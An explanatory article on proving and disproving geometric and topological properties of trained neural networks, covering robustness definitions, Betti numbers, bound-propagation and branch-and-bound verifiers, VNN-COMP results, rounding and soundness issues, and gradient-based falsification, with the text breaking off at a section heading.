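# Verifying and Falsifying Geometric and Topological Properties of Trained Neural Networks

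## What are geometric and topological properties of a trained network, and what counts as checking them?

Researchers in neural network verification try to prove or disprove precise statements about neural networks. Some statements concern geometry, such as how far an input can move before the network's answer changes. Others concern topology, the study of how a shape is connected, including how many separate pieces it has and whether it has holes.

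A neural network is a function that passes a list of numbers through a series of layers and returns another list. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants and then applies a simple non-linear function, very often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Training adjusts the weights and constants until the outputs fit a set of examples. After training, the weights and constants stay fixed, so the same input always gives the same output. If ReLUs are the network's only non-linear parts, it is piecewise linear, meaning that its input space divides into flat-sided cells and a single linear formula holds within each cell.

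A classifier is a network that returns a score for each possible label, and its answer is the label with the highest score. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) uses the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits as an example. Each image has 28 × 28 pixels, and each pixel is a number between 0 (black) and 1 (white), so an image is a point in a space of 784 dimensions. The classifier assigns a label to every point in that space, although most of the points look like noise. The *decision region* of a label is the set of all inputs that receive it. The *decision boundary* is the set of points where two regions meet and the scores of their labels tie. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017) describes the boundary as a surface of d − 1 dimensions in a space of d dimensions. For a classifier with two inputs, the boundary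 is a curve in the plane.

### Properties and local robustness

Nobody can write down a mathematical definition of "this image shows a cat". Albarghouthi concludes that proving such a classifier correct outright is unrealistic, but that people can still state narrower requirements. A *property* (or specification) is a precise statement about a network, and it usually has two parts. The *precondition* picks out a set of inputs, and the *postcondition* sets a requirement for their outputs. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, write the pair as ⟨P, Q⟩ and the property of a network f as:

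for every input x: P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x))

A *counterexample* is an input that meets the precondition but whose output breaks the postcondition. In Albarghouthi's toy example, the function adds 1 to its input x, the precondition is x ≤ 0.1, and the postcondition is that the output is at most 1. The input 0.1 gives 1.1, so the property is false.

Some properties come from experts. In ACAS Xu, which Cordeiro and colleagues describe as the field's oldest benchmark, a network receives five measurements about an aircraft and an intruder and returns one of five manoeuvre advisories. The engineers who designed the collision avoidance software wrote nine properties for it. One is that the network must not return "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and approaching.

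Image classifiers seldom come with rules of that kind, and the property that researchers have studied most for them is *local robustness*. It requires that the label stay the same throughout a *norm ball*, which is the set of all inputs within a chosen distance ε (the radius) of a given input x₀. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, express it through the scores. If k is the label that the network should give and fₖ is its score, the property is:

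for every x: ‖x − x₀‖ₚ ≤ ε ⇒ fₖ(x) > fⱼ(x) for every other label j

The value of p determines how distance is measured. With p = 2, it is ordinary straight-line distance and the ball is round. With p = ∞, it is the largest change to any single coordinate, so the ball is a box, and no pixel in an image may change by more than ε. Liu and colleagues note that p = ∞ and p = 1 (the sum of the absolute changes) are common because they lead to linear constraints. This makes computation easier, but it doesn't guarantee that a person would consider a change small whenever the measured distance is small.

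Cordeiro and colleagues use a different version, which requires the output scores to change by at most a small amount δ while the input stays in the ball. A network can satisfy one version and fail the other. If two labels nearly tie, a tiny change in the scores can change the label, and if one label leads by a wide margin, the scores can change by much more than δ without changing the label.

For example, suppose a classifier on the plane gives label A inside a disc of radius 1 around the origin and label B everywhere else. The point (0.5, 0) is a straight-line distance of 0.5 from the decision boundary, so local robustness holds there for ε = 0.4. It fails for ε = 0.6, with the point (1.05, 0) as a counterexample.

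### Geometric and topological properties

*Geometric* properties depend on measurements of distance (how far an input lies from the decision boundary), slope (how fast the scores change as the input moves) or curvature (how sharply the boundary bends). For example, Fawzi and colleagues measured the curvature of two image classifiers' decision boundaries near each of 1,000 images and found the boundaries almost flat in most directions.

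*Topological* properties stay the same when a shape is stretched or bent without tearing it or gluing parts of it together. Formally, two shapes are topologically equivalent if a continuous function with a continuous inverse maps one onto the other. Guss and Salakhutdinov (2018), in *On Characterizing the Capacity of Neural Networks using Algebraic Topology*, point out that the number of holes and the number of separate regions are topological properties, whereas curvature is not. Enlarging the disc of label A a hundredfold or squashing it into an ellipse changes its distances and curvature but leaves it in one piece without a hole.

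The *Betti numbers* of a shape count its connected pieces (b₀), independent loops (b₁) and enclosed voids (b₂).

| Shape | b₀ | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disc | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Two separate discs | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Ring | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Two discs and two rings, all separate | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Hollow sphere | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Hollow doughnut | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The ring has b₁ = 1 because a loop around its hole cannot shrink to a point without leaving the ring. The hollow doughnut has b₁ = 2 because one such loop runs around the tube and another around the central hole, and it has b₂ = 1 because the surface encloses a void. In higher-dimensional spaces, the list continues with b₃ and beyond. Topologically equivalent shapes have the same Betti numbers, but so do some shapes that are not equivalent, such as a point and a disc.

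A classifier can have a geometric property without a topological one, or the reverse. Suppose the disc of label A contains a pocket of label B, of radius 0.01, around the point (−0.5, 0). The pocket makes a hole in the region of label A, so b₁ rises from 0 to 1. Local robustness at (0.5, 0) with ε = 0.4 still holds, because the pocket lies outside that ball. The reverse case matters more in practice. Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, stress that a region can be large and in one piece even though a tiny change pushes an image across its boundary. A classifier may therefore fail every test of local robustness and still have regions with the simplest possible topology.

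Cordeiro and colleagues use the term "geometric property" more narrowly, for properties based on the geometry of the data, regardless of what the data mean. They include local robustness in this group. They call requirements on all inputs, whether or not those inputs are near the data, "hyper-properties", and they call rules like those of ACAS Xu "domain-specific". Under the broader definition above, requiring robustness around every possible input is also geometric, because it concerns distances.

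### Verification, falsification and validation

A *verifier* is a program that tries to prove that a network has a property. The precondition usually covers infinitely many inputs, so a verifier has to reason about whole sets of inputs rather than test them one by one. A *falsifier* is a program that searches for a counterexample. If it finds one, anyone can confirm the result by running the network on that input. If it finds none, the network may still lack the property, because the search may have missed a counterexample.

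Liu and colleagues distinguish three answers that a verifier can give: the property holds, the property is violated, or the result is unknown. A verifier is *sound* if it never reports a false property as proved. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Many verifiers give up completeness for speed by overestimating the set of possible outputs. Suppose the outputs for a given precondition lie between 0 and 1, and the postcondition requires them to be less than 1.5. A verifier that can only establish that they lie between 0 and 2 cannot prove this property, even though it is true. The verifier is still sound, because its estimate includes every real output and therefore any violation.

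Engineers separate *verification* from *validation*. NASA's systems engineering guidance describes verification as proof that "the product was done right" and validation as proof that "the right product was done". For a neural network, verification checks whether the network meets a property, and validation checks whether that property is the right one to demand. NASA warns that a product can pass verification and fail validation. For example, a verifier might prove that a car's network gives the same label to a photograph of a stop sign under any change of up to 1 per cent to each pixel. The proof would not cover a stop sign with graffiti on it, which can differ from the clean one by far more than 1 per cent in some pixels. Albarghouthi is among those who think that specification is harder than verification.

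Machine-learning papers often use "validation" more loosely. Liu and colleagues use it to mean running a network on many inputs and inspecting the outputs. VALU3S's *Machine Learning Model Validation*, a page from a European project on the safety of automated systems, describes a "validation dataset" that developers use to choose design features such as the number of layers. Neither activity determines whether a formal property is the right one.

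### What refutes a topological statement

Local robustness makes a claim about every input in a ball, so one input is enough to refute it. Some geometric properties compare two inputs. Albarghouthi's example is a network that predicts house prices and should never predict a lower price when the floor area grows. A limit L on the slope has the same form:

for every x and x′: ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

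Here a counterexample is a pair of inputs. Running the network on both of them is still enough to confirm it.

The statement that a decision region R is in one piece has a different form. Fawzi and colleagues define it through paths:

for every x₁ and x₂ in R there exists a continuous path from x₁ to x₂ that stays inside R

Because the statement contains "there exists", refuting it requires two inputs and a proof that every path between them leaves the region. A single input cannot refute it, and neither can a pair on its own, because some winding path within the region might still join the two.

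*Finding ∀∃ Hyperbugs using Symbolic Execution* (Correnson, Nießen and colleagues, 2024) addresses the same difficulty in ordinary software. (∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there exists".) One of its examples is a program that counts votes for two candidates. If the program treats the candidates alike, then for every run there exists another run in which the two totals are swapped. To show that a program is biased, a tester must find one run and prove that no other run has the swapped totals. Common bug-finding tools explore only some of a program's runs, so they cannot supply that proof. The paper does not deal with neural networks, but the difficulty comes from the logical form of the property, so it applies to them too.

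Suppose that label A in the plane example now occupies two discs of radius 1, centred at (−2, 0) and (2, 0), and that every other point has label B. To disprove that the region of label A is connected, we need more than the two centres. It would be enough to also know that every point on the vertical line through the origin has label B, because any path between the discs must cross that line. This fact is a property with a precondition (the input lies on the line) and a postcondition (the label is B), and it covers infinitely many inputs. Disproving connectedness in this way therefore takes a verifier, whereas a falsifier alone can disprove local robustness.

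Proving connectedness is no easier. A path between two inputs shows only that those two are connected, which leaves infinitely many other pairs to check, and the path contains infinitely many points whose labels also need checking. Fawzi and colleagues therefore call their path search a heuristic.

Statements about holes have the same logical form, one dimension up. A region is *simply connected* if it is in one piece and every loop inside it can shrink to a point without leaving it. The loop condition means that for every loop there is a disc-like surface inside the region with that loop as its edge. Swaminathan and Akgün try to construct such surfaces for sampled loops. If their program uses up its budget before finding a surface, they record the loop as unresolved, because a surface might still exist.

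### Properties fixed in advance and properties computed from data

In all the examples so far, a person specifies the property before the check begins. For local robustness, that person chooses the distance measure and the radius. Only the point x₀ at the centre of the ball comes from the data, and the requirement does not depend on the shape of the dataset.

The property to check can instead be computed from a dataset. *Topological Parallax* (Smith, Catanzaro and colleagues, 2023) starts with a finite dataset and a trained model that accepts some inputs and rejects others. It proposes that the gaps in the set of accepted inputs should match the prominent features in the shape of the dataset. It finds these features with persistent homology, which estimates the pieces, loops and voids of a shape from sample points by recording the range of scales over which each persists. The number and size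 of the holes the accepted set should have therefore depend on the dataset, and nobody has to choose them beforehand.

Smith and colleagues remark that research on verification and falsification has mostly dealt with how to check properties, and much less with how to define them. Computing the property from data addresses that gap, but one must still validate whether the dataset's shape reflects the inputs the network will receive in use or only accidents of data collection.

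## How does a verifier prove a property?

A verifier proves a property by showing that no counterexample exists. For a network f with precondition P and postcondition Q, it has to settle whether any input x satisfies:

P(x) and not Q(f(x))

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on an annual contest between verifiers. Each specification file in the contest describes what would count as a counterexample. A tool answers "sat" (satisfiable) if it finds an input that fits the description, and "unsat" if it proves that no input does.

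Liu and colleagues sort verification methods into three families. *Reachability* methods compute the set of values that each layer can produce. *Optimisation* methods write the network as a system of constraints and look for the worst output that the constraints allow. *Search* methods divide the problem into cases and usually rely on reachability or optimisation to decide each case. Current tools combine the three, and a network with two neurons is enough to show how:

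y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

Both inputs lie between −1 and 1, so the precondition covers a square. The property to prove is that y is at most 2.5, which is true because the largest possible output is 2. The network reaches that value everywhere on the right-hand edge of the square, where x₁ = 1 and y = (1 + x₂) + (1 − x₂). Below, z₁ and z₂ are the sums that enter the two ReLUs, and a₁ and a₂ are the values that come out.

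### Interval bounds

The simplest reachability method records only the lowest and highest value of each quantity, called *interval bounds*. Since x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, z₁ and z₂ lie between −2 and 2. The ReLUs replace negative values with zero, so a₁ and a₂ lie between 0 and 2, and y lies between 0 and 4. The upper bound of 4 exceeds 2.5, so this method can't prove the property.

The bound is too high because it treats the two neurons as independent. The sum z₁ equals 2 only at the input (1, 1), and z₂ equals 2 only at (1, −1), so no input makes both equal to 2. The pairs (z₁, z₂) that the network can produce form a diamond with corners at (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). Interval bounds replace the diamond with the square around it, and the bound of 4 comes from that square's corner at (2, 2).

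Other reachability methods use shapes that fit more closely. A *zonotope* is a centre plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by a number between −1 and 1. The diamond is a zonotope with centre (0, 0) and vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), so a tool that uses zonotopes represents it exactly. The tool loses precision when the ReLUs turn the diamond into a triangle, because every zonotope is symmetric about its centre and a triangle isn't. A *star set* allows any linear constraints on the multipliers, so it can represent the triangle, although a ReLU may turn one star set into several.

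### Linear relaxation

The graph of a ReLU is a line with a bend at zero. A *linear relaxation* replaces the bent line with a region that has straight edges and contains it. If z can be as low as l and as high as u, with l negative and u positive, then:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The right-hand side is the straight line that joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. Together with the lower limits 0 and z, it encloses a triangle. In the example, l = −2 and u = 2, so each a is at most z/2 + 1. Adding the two bounds gives:

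y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

The terms in x₂ cancel. Interval bounds miss this cancellation because they keep numbers instead of formulas. The new bound is better than 4 but still above 2.5. At the input (1, 0), for example, the relaxation allows a₁ and a₂ to be 1.5 each, but their real values are both 1.

An optimisation method can hand the same inequalities to a solver for *linear programs*, which are problems that ask for the largest value of a linear expression under linear constraints. The solver also returns 3. To get the exact answer, the method can add a variable d for each neuron, require d to be 0 or 1, and use these constraints:

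a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ 2d, a ≤ z + 2(1 − d)

The constraints force a to equal z when d = 1 and to equal 0 when d = 0. A solver for *mixed-integer programs*, which allow whole-number variables like d, finds the true maximum of 2. If we let d take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints describe the triangle again and the maximum returns to 3.

Some optimisation methods solve the *dual* problem, in which each constraint has a multiplier. Any permitted choice of multipliers gives a valid bound, and better choices give tighter ones. A tool can therefore stop early and still return a sound bound.

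### Splitting into cases

A ReLU is linear once we know whether it is on (z ≥ 0, so a = z) or off (z ≤ 0, so a = 0). Splitting both neurons into on and off gives four cases. If both are on, y = 2x₁. If only the first is on, y = x₁ + x₂. If only the second is on, y = x₁ − x₂. If both are off, y = 0. None of these formulas exceeds 2 on the square, so the four cases establish that the exact maximum is 2.

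*Branch and bound* usually gets by with fewer cases. It computes a bound for the whole problem, splits only if the bound is too weak, and drops any case in which the bound already proves the property. With the linear relaxation as the source of bounds, the example goes as follows:

| Case | Upper bound on y | Is "y ≤ 2.5" proved? |
|---|---|---|
| Whole square | 3 | No, so split the first neuron |
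| First neuron off | 2 | Yes |
| First neuron on | 3 | No, so split the second neuron |
| Both neurons on | 2 | Yes |
| First on, second off | 2 | Yes |

The case where the first neuron is off needs no further split, so three final cases are enough. Splitting only the first neuron is not enough, because at the input (1, 1) the relaxation still allows a₂ to be 1 when its real value is 0.

A tool can also split the inputs. If we cut the square down the middle, the relaxation gives at most 4/3 for the left half and 8/3 for the right half. Cutting the right half into an upper and a lower quarter lowers the bound to exactly 2.5 in each, which is just enough. More cuts would bring the bound closer to 2. Input splitting works best when a network has few inputs. The developers of PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, split inputs for smaller networks and problems, and split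 neurons in larger ReLU networks.

A network with n neurons has up to 2ⁿ on/off combinations, but a verifier only needs to split the *unstable* neurons, which can be either on or off within the precondition. If the precondition in the example were the smaller box with x₁ between 0.5 and 1 and x₂ between −0.25 and 0.25, interval bounds would show that both neurons are always on, and the relaxation would be exact without any split. This is one reason local robustness is easier to prove for a small radius than for a large one.

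### Reluplex and the worst case

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) combines search with optimisation. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, to handle ReLUs. The algorithm first treats each neuron's input z and output a as separate variables and looks for values that satisfy the linear constraints. It then repairs, one at a time, the neurons whose values violate a = ReLU(z). A repair may violate other constraints, so the process repeats. If the same neuron needs repair too many times, the algorithm considers its on case (a = z) and off case (a = 0) separately.

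To prove y ≤ 2.5 in the example, the algorithm would search for an input with y > 2.5. It might begin with the input (1, 0), where z₁ = z₂ = 1, and set a₁ = a₂ = 1.3, so that y = 2.6. These values satisfy the linear constraints but violate both ReLU constraints. Correcting a₁ to 1 lowers y to 2.3, and raising a₂ to bring y back above 2.5 moves a₂ further from its correct value. No sequence of repairs can succeed, because no counterexample exists. After the algorithm splits the neurons, the simplex method finds that the linear constraints have no solution in any of the resulting cases, which completes the proof. Postponing the splits helps when the repairs settle a query before many neurons need splitting.

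Katz and colleagues applied Reluplex to the ACAS Xu aircraft networks. Albarghouthi describes one desired property, that the network should advise a right turn when an intruder approaches from the left. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe the ACAS Xu benchmark as 45 networks with 300 neurons each and ten properties (Cordeiro and colleagues count nine). Four of the properties apply to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, which makes 186 problems. The original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems within a limit of 116 seconds each, proving the property in 139 and finding counterexamples in 47.

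The 2017 paper also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem (here, a counterexample) can be checked quickly, but nobody knows an algorithm that is fast in every case. The proof encodes 3-SAT, another NP-complete problem, as a verification problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r", and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true.

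A network can represent such a formula with one input for each logical variable, where 1 means true and 0 means false. For the clause above, the neuron ReLU(1 − p − q − (1 − r)) outputs 0 if the clause is true and 1 if it is false. Inputs between 0 and 1 have no logical meaning, and the expression x − ReLU(2x − 1) detects them, because it equals 0 only when x is 0 or 1. An input that makes all these quantities zero exists only if the formula has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every 3-SAT formula quickly.

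This construction needs more inputs as the formula gains variables. In *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, Ferlez and Shoukry (2020) studied the case where the number of inputs stays fixed while the number of neurons grows. They gave algorithms for networks with a single hidden layer and for "two-level lattice" networks, which select among linear functions by taking minimums and then maximums. The running time of these algorithms grows polynomially with the number of neurons but exponentially with the number of inputs.

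Their method cuts the input space along hyperplanes (lines, if there are two inputs) so that the network is linear in each region, and then solves linear programs region by region. With N hyperplanes and n inputs, the number of regions is at most:

C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, n)

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from N. The two-neuron example has N = 2 and n = 2, which gives 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 regions, the same four cases as before. A single hidden layer of 300 neurons with five inputs has at most about 20 billion regions. With the 784 inputs of a small digit image, the limit rises to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰. The result also doesn't make deep networks easy. Ferlez and Shoukry point out that some deep networks have exponentially many linear pieces, so rewriting one as a two-level lattice would produce an exponentially larger network.

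### Keeping formulas and choosing what to split

*Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) introduced Neurify, a tool that combines search with reachability. Neurify keeps an upper and a lower bound for each neuron, both written as formulas in the network's inputs. ReluVal, an earlier tool from the same group, also kept formulas but generally replaced them with plain numbers when a neuron was unstable. In the two-neuron example, ReluVal's method gives the interval bound of 4.

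Neurify instead encloses an unstable ReLU between two parallel lines. With l and u as before:

uz/(u − l) ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

In the example, the lines are z/2 and z/2 + 1. Adding the formulas for the two neurons cancels x₂ and gives x₁ ≤ y ≤ x₁ + 2, so y lies between −1 and 3. This *symbolic linear relaxation* carries the cancellation into later layers.

If the bounds are too loose to prove the property, Neurify refines them. It estimates how strongly each unstable neuron affects the output, splits the most influential one, and gives both cases to a linear-program solver. Splitting a less influential neuron would also double the number of cases, but might not improve the bound much. If the solver finds an input that seems to break the property, Neurify runs the real network on it. If the network also breaks the property, the input is a counterexample. Otherwise, the input is a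 product of the relaxation, and Neurify continues refining.

### Branch and bound in α,β-CROWN

The verifier α,β-CROWN, led by a team at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, builds on the same ideas. It works backwards from the output, replacing each ReLU with a linear bound until only the inputs remain. For an upper bound, it uses a neuron's upper line if the neuron's weight in the formula is positive and the lower line if the weight is negative. The calculation is mostly matrix multiplication, so a graphics processor (GPU) can bound many cases at once.

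The α in the name refers to the slope of the lower line. ReLU(z) ≥ αz for any α between 0 and 1, so the tool can use any slope in that range. If both neurons in the example use the same slope, then y ≥ 2αx₁, whose minimum on the square is −2α. A slope of 1/2, as in Neurify, gives a lower bound of −1, while a slope of 0 gives the true minimum, 0. In a large network no single slope is best everywhere, so α,β-CROWN adjusts the slopes step by step to tighten the final bound, which remains valid throughout.

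The β concerns the conditions that splitting adds. Take the case in which the first neuron is on, so that x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0. There, y ≥ x₁ + x₂. If the tool ignored the condition and minimised this formula over the whole square, it would get −2. Because x₁ + x₂ isn't negative in this case, the tool can subtract any non-negative multiple of it and still have a valid lower bound:

y ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − β(x₁ + x₂)

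With β = 1, the bound becomes 0. The tool adjusts β along with α, so it accounts for the condition without calling a linear-program solver for every case.

The developers have also added *cutting planes*, extra inequalities that every real behaviour of the network satisfies but some relaxed solutions violate, which tighten the relaxation. For smaller networks, the tool can use mixed-integer programming, with α-CROWN supplying the values of l and u for each neuron. It can also split functions other than ReLU, so it isn't limited to piecewise linear networks. In 2025, the team introduced a method for discarding parts of a case that cannot contain a counterexample, and reported that it cut the problem size and running time by more than half for one kind of control network.

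### How much can current tools prove?

In VNN-COMP, each *instance* consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and each benchmark is a set of related instances. The organisers run all the tools on rented computers of equal cost. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, an unsolved instance earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150 points. If tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply a counterexample that works. The best tool on each benchmark scores 100 and the others score in proportion, so every benchmark has equal weight.

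The 2025 contest had 16 benchmarks in its regular track and nine in an extended track. The regular track contained the benchmarks that at least half of the participants voted for. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the networks ranged in size from about 100 parameters (weights and constants) to 138 million, in the image classifier VGGNet-16. Seven tools completed the contest. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues ranked 13 tools on 24 regular benchmarks.

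| Tool | 2025 score (maximum 1,600) | 2026 score (maximum 2,400) |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 2,344.0 |
| Vibecheck | – | 2,278.6 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,813.6 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,725.5 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 1,149.5 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 1,055.5 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 489.3 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 450.8 |

α,β-CROWN won in both years. It solved 2,575 regular instances in 2025 (1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples) and 3,164 of the 3,373 in 2026. The 2026 runner-up, Vibecheck, is a new verifier that two developers at Stony Brook University built in about two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

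Comparing α,β-CROWN with SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entrant, suggests how much splitting contributes. SuperSimple searches for a counterexample by following the network's gradient, then tries linear relaxation with and without adjustable slopes, and stops without splitting. On ACAS Xu it proved 54 properties, compared with 139 for α,β-CROWN. On the CIFAR-100 image benchmark it proved none, compared with 127 for α,β-CROWN, but the benchmark's designers had removed the instances that basic linear relaxation could prove.

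The 2026 results for α,β-CROWN on six benchmarks show that the number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cersyve (control systems) | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu (aircraft) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Collins RUL (aircraft maintenance) | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
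| CORA (small images) | 575,000–1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| CIFAR-100 (small images) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| cGAN (generated images) | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |

The cGAN benchmark includes the largest networks in the table, yet only one of its 21 instances remained unsolved. Its networks have five inputs, and verifiers had an average of about 17 minutes per instance, compared with 30 seconds for CORA. Most benchmarks are also designed to avoid trivial or hopeless instances, so these figures don't show what share of all properties a tool could prove.

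A better test of the effect of size is to widen a network and keep everything else the same. Konstantin Kaulen did this for a benchmark of image classifiers, using training methods that make networks easier to verify. He ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 robustness properties for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per property. For CIFAR-10 images and a perturbation radius of 2/255, it timed out on 6.58 per cent of properties for the standard network and 14.33 per cent for the wider one. At a radius of 8/255, width made almost no difference to the timeout rate (1.34 per cent for the standard network and 1.32 per cent for the wider one), although both networks were much less accurate, classifying only about 57 per cent of images correctly.

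Another benchmark, Relusplitter, makes a problem harder without changing the function the network computes. It rewrites the network so that stable neurons become unstable, which leaves the verifier with more neurons to split. The difficulty of a proof therefore depends on how a network represents its function as well as on the function itself.

### What a proof leaves out

A proof applies only to the exact network that the verifier received, which may differ from the one in use. Several competition networks are simplified stand-ins, and proofs about them don't carry over to the originals. For a database lookup benchmark, the designers replaced a tree of small networks with one larger network because verifiers had trouble with the step that chooses between branches. The YOLO object detection benchmark replaces the main part of the original detector with a much smaller network.

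Rounding is a more general problem. The mathematics behind most verifiers assumes exact real numbers, but computers store numbers to a limited precision and round after each operation. The order of operations can therefore change the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Different processors may add the same numbers in different orders. Liu and colleagues leave rounding outside the scope of their survey, so when they call a method sound, they mean sound in exact arithmetic. PyRAT does account for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

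Rounding affected the results of the 2025 competition. The organisers found counterexamples that broke a property on one computer and satisfied it on another. They therefore scored the contest twice, once strictly and once accepting counterexamples that missed by up to 0.000001. They marked many more proofs as wrong under the second method. The table shows the number of wrong answers under both methods and the 2026 figures. The counts include answers that lacked a required counterexample.

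| Tool | 2025, strict | 2025, with tolerance | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |

Ladner and colleagues explain that a tolerance is risky because loosening the constraints changes the problem. One tool can correctly prove the original property while another finds a counterexample to the looser version. In 2026, a counterexample's input had to meet the precondition exactly, and its output had to break the postcondition when the organisers ran the network with a fixed version of the software. A tool still earned points for a counterexample whose output missed by at most 0.0001, but such a near miss no longer counted against another tool's proof. The organisers concede that no such rule can settle cases very close to the limit, because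 their own reference calculation also involves rounding.

Verifiers can also contain ordinary programming errors. Agate, a new tool in 2026, gave 955 answers that the organisers marked as wrong. Its developer traced the invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that prepared them for submission. Running the network on an invalid counterexample exposes the error, but a false proof is harder to detect because the organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. They notice a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample, and otherwise the tool that gave it receives 10 points.

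SobolBox's false proofs have a different cause. The tool estimates the range of outputs from samples and from searches around the most extreme ones, and reports "unsat" if the estimated range contains no violation. The true range may be wider, so the method isn't sound, as its developer acknowledges.

Two benchmarks test verifiers on problems with known answers. SAT ReLU takes 50 logical formulas that have a solution and 50 that don't, and encodes them as networks much as the NP-completeness proof does. SoundnessBench includes instances with planted counterexamples that standard searches are unlikely to find. A verifier that claims to prove one of these instances must be wrong. By contrast, a benchmark for vision transformers, a newer type of image network, leaves out the instances in which its designers found a counterexample. They warn that it may therefore fail to reveal unsound verifiers.

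These tests can expose an unsound tool but can't show that a particular proof is correct. The competition's organisers hope eventually to require each tool to output its proof in a form that a separate program can check. Users would then have to trust the checker instead of the verifier.

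## How does a falsifier find a violation?

A falsifier can use any search method, even random guessing, because running the network is enough to confirm a counterexample. A poor method may miss counterexamples, but it won't lead the falsifier to report a false one.

### Turning a property into a score

Most falsifiers start by turning the property into a *violation score*, a number that is positive exactly when the output breaks the postcondition. If the property requires an output y to be at most c, the violation score is y − c. For local robustness with correct label k, it is the largest value of fⱼ(x) − fₖ(x) over the other labels j. (A value of exactly zero means a tie, which also breaks the strict version of the property.)

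The score for a property with several parts combines the scores of those parts. If the postcondition requires A and B, breaking either one is enough, so the violation score is the larger of the two. If it requires A or B, an input must break both, so the score is the smaller. Kundu, Gon and Ray (2025), in *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, apply the same rules with the opposite sign to behaviour over time. For the requirement that an aircraft stay above the ground for 15 seconds, their score is its lowest altitude in that period. They call this score "robustness", a usage unrelated to norm balls.

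### Following the gradient

*Projected gradient ascent* repeatedly adjusts an input to raise its violation score. Most papers call it projected gradient descent (PGD), after the version that lowers a quantity. The method starts from an input that meets the precondition and takes a step in the direction of the gradient, which lists how fast the score changes with each input coordinate. If the new point doesn't meet the precondition, the method replaces it with the nearest point that does. For a box, this means clipping each coordinate to its limits. The method repeats these steps until the score is positive or time runs out.

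Take the two-neuron network from the previous section, y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with both inputs between −1 and 1, and the false claim that y is at most 1.5. At (0.2, 0.1) both neurons are on, so y = 2x₁ and the gradient is (2, 0). If each step adds a quarter of the gradient, the search goes as follows:

| Step | Input | y | Violation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.4 | −1.1 |
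| 1 | (0.7, 0.1) | 1.4 | −0.1 |
| 2 | (1.2, 0.1), clipped to (1, 0.1) | 2 | 0.5 |

Running the network on (1, 0.1) gives 1.1 + 0.9 = 2, which settles the matter.

A search from (−0.5, 0.1) fails. Both neurons are off at and around that point, so y is 0 throughout the area, the gradient is zero, and the search stalls with a violation score of −1.5. This flat area covers a quarter of the square, and small steps from anywhere else lead to a counterexample. A random start therefore has a one in four chance of stalling, but the chance that five independent random starts all stall is less than one in a thousand. This is why PGD usually restarts from several random points.

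The claim that y is at most 2.5 is true. The search from (0.2, 0.1) again reaches (1, 0.1), where the violation score is −0.5, and clipping prevents further progress. The final score is negative, as it was when the search stalled on the false claim, so a failed search doesn't show whether the property is true or the search missed a counterexample.

### Rewriting other properties as robustness problems

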